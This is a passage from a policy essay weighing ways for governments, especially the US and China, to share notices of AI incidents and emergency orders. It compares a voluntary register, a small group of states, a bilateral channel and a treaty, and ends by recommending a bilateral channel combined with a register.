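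The wider relationship is also fragile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the Shenzhen meeting, reports analysts' concern about new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal. If either government began to use AI alerts as leverage in those disputes, the other would have less reason to send them.

### Where to begin

Governments could start with a voluntary register, a small group, a US-China channel or a treaty. These options differ mainly in who takes part and how much a government risks by filing.

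| Starting point | Reason to file | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary register | Governments choose what to disclose | They can omit the most important orders |
| Small group of states | Allies can share secrets and act on warnings | China would probably be absent |
| US-China channel | Matching would be worth the most | Other affected countries would learn nothing |
| Treaty duty | Silence could carry a penalty | Negotiations could take years, and leading states might refuse |

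A voluntary register would be the easiest to create, and officials could use it to test the form of the notice. However, governments might stop reporting to it over time. More than 100 governments a year reported to the United Nations register of arms transfers in the early 2000s, but fewer than half as many did in some later years. An AI register would probably attract routine reports from cooperative governments but few about secret training runs.

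A small group of countries could go further. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on the technical capacity for verification. Those institutes could also exchange sealed annexes and test one another's models for a reported flaw. Disclosure would be less risky among allies, but the group would exclude so many relevant rivals that a government could gain little from matching restrictions.

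IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and to prepare verification measures. The two governments have published no definition of an incident, so they could agree that an alert sent through their bilateral channel must include any emergency order issued in response. This would be a much smaller step than negotiating a new treaty. They would still have to decide whether to include orders like the June directive, and the United States might refuse, since it wants to keep chip controls out of the channel.

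Practice would also help. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. The two governments could send each other test notices about invented incidents, which would reveal missing contacts and mistranslated terms without exposing a real weakness.

A treaty could set a common deadline and a penalty for failing to notify, and it would be the natural place for an agreed limit on AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a more ambitious proposal of this kind from the AI Futures Project, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by requiring more transparency from AI companies. But governments that won't yet say who answers the incident line are unlikely to accept a binding duty soon.

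The best first step is probably to add emergency orders to the US-China channel and publish a short version of each notice in a voluntary register. The rival most able to match the restriction would get the sensitive details through the channel, while users and governments elsewhere would at least learn from the register what had stopped and when to expect a decision.
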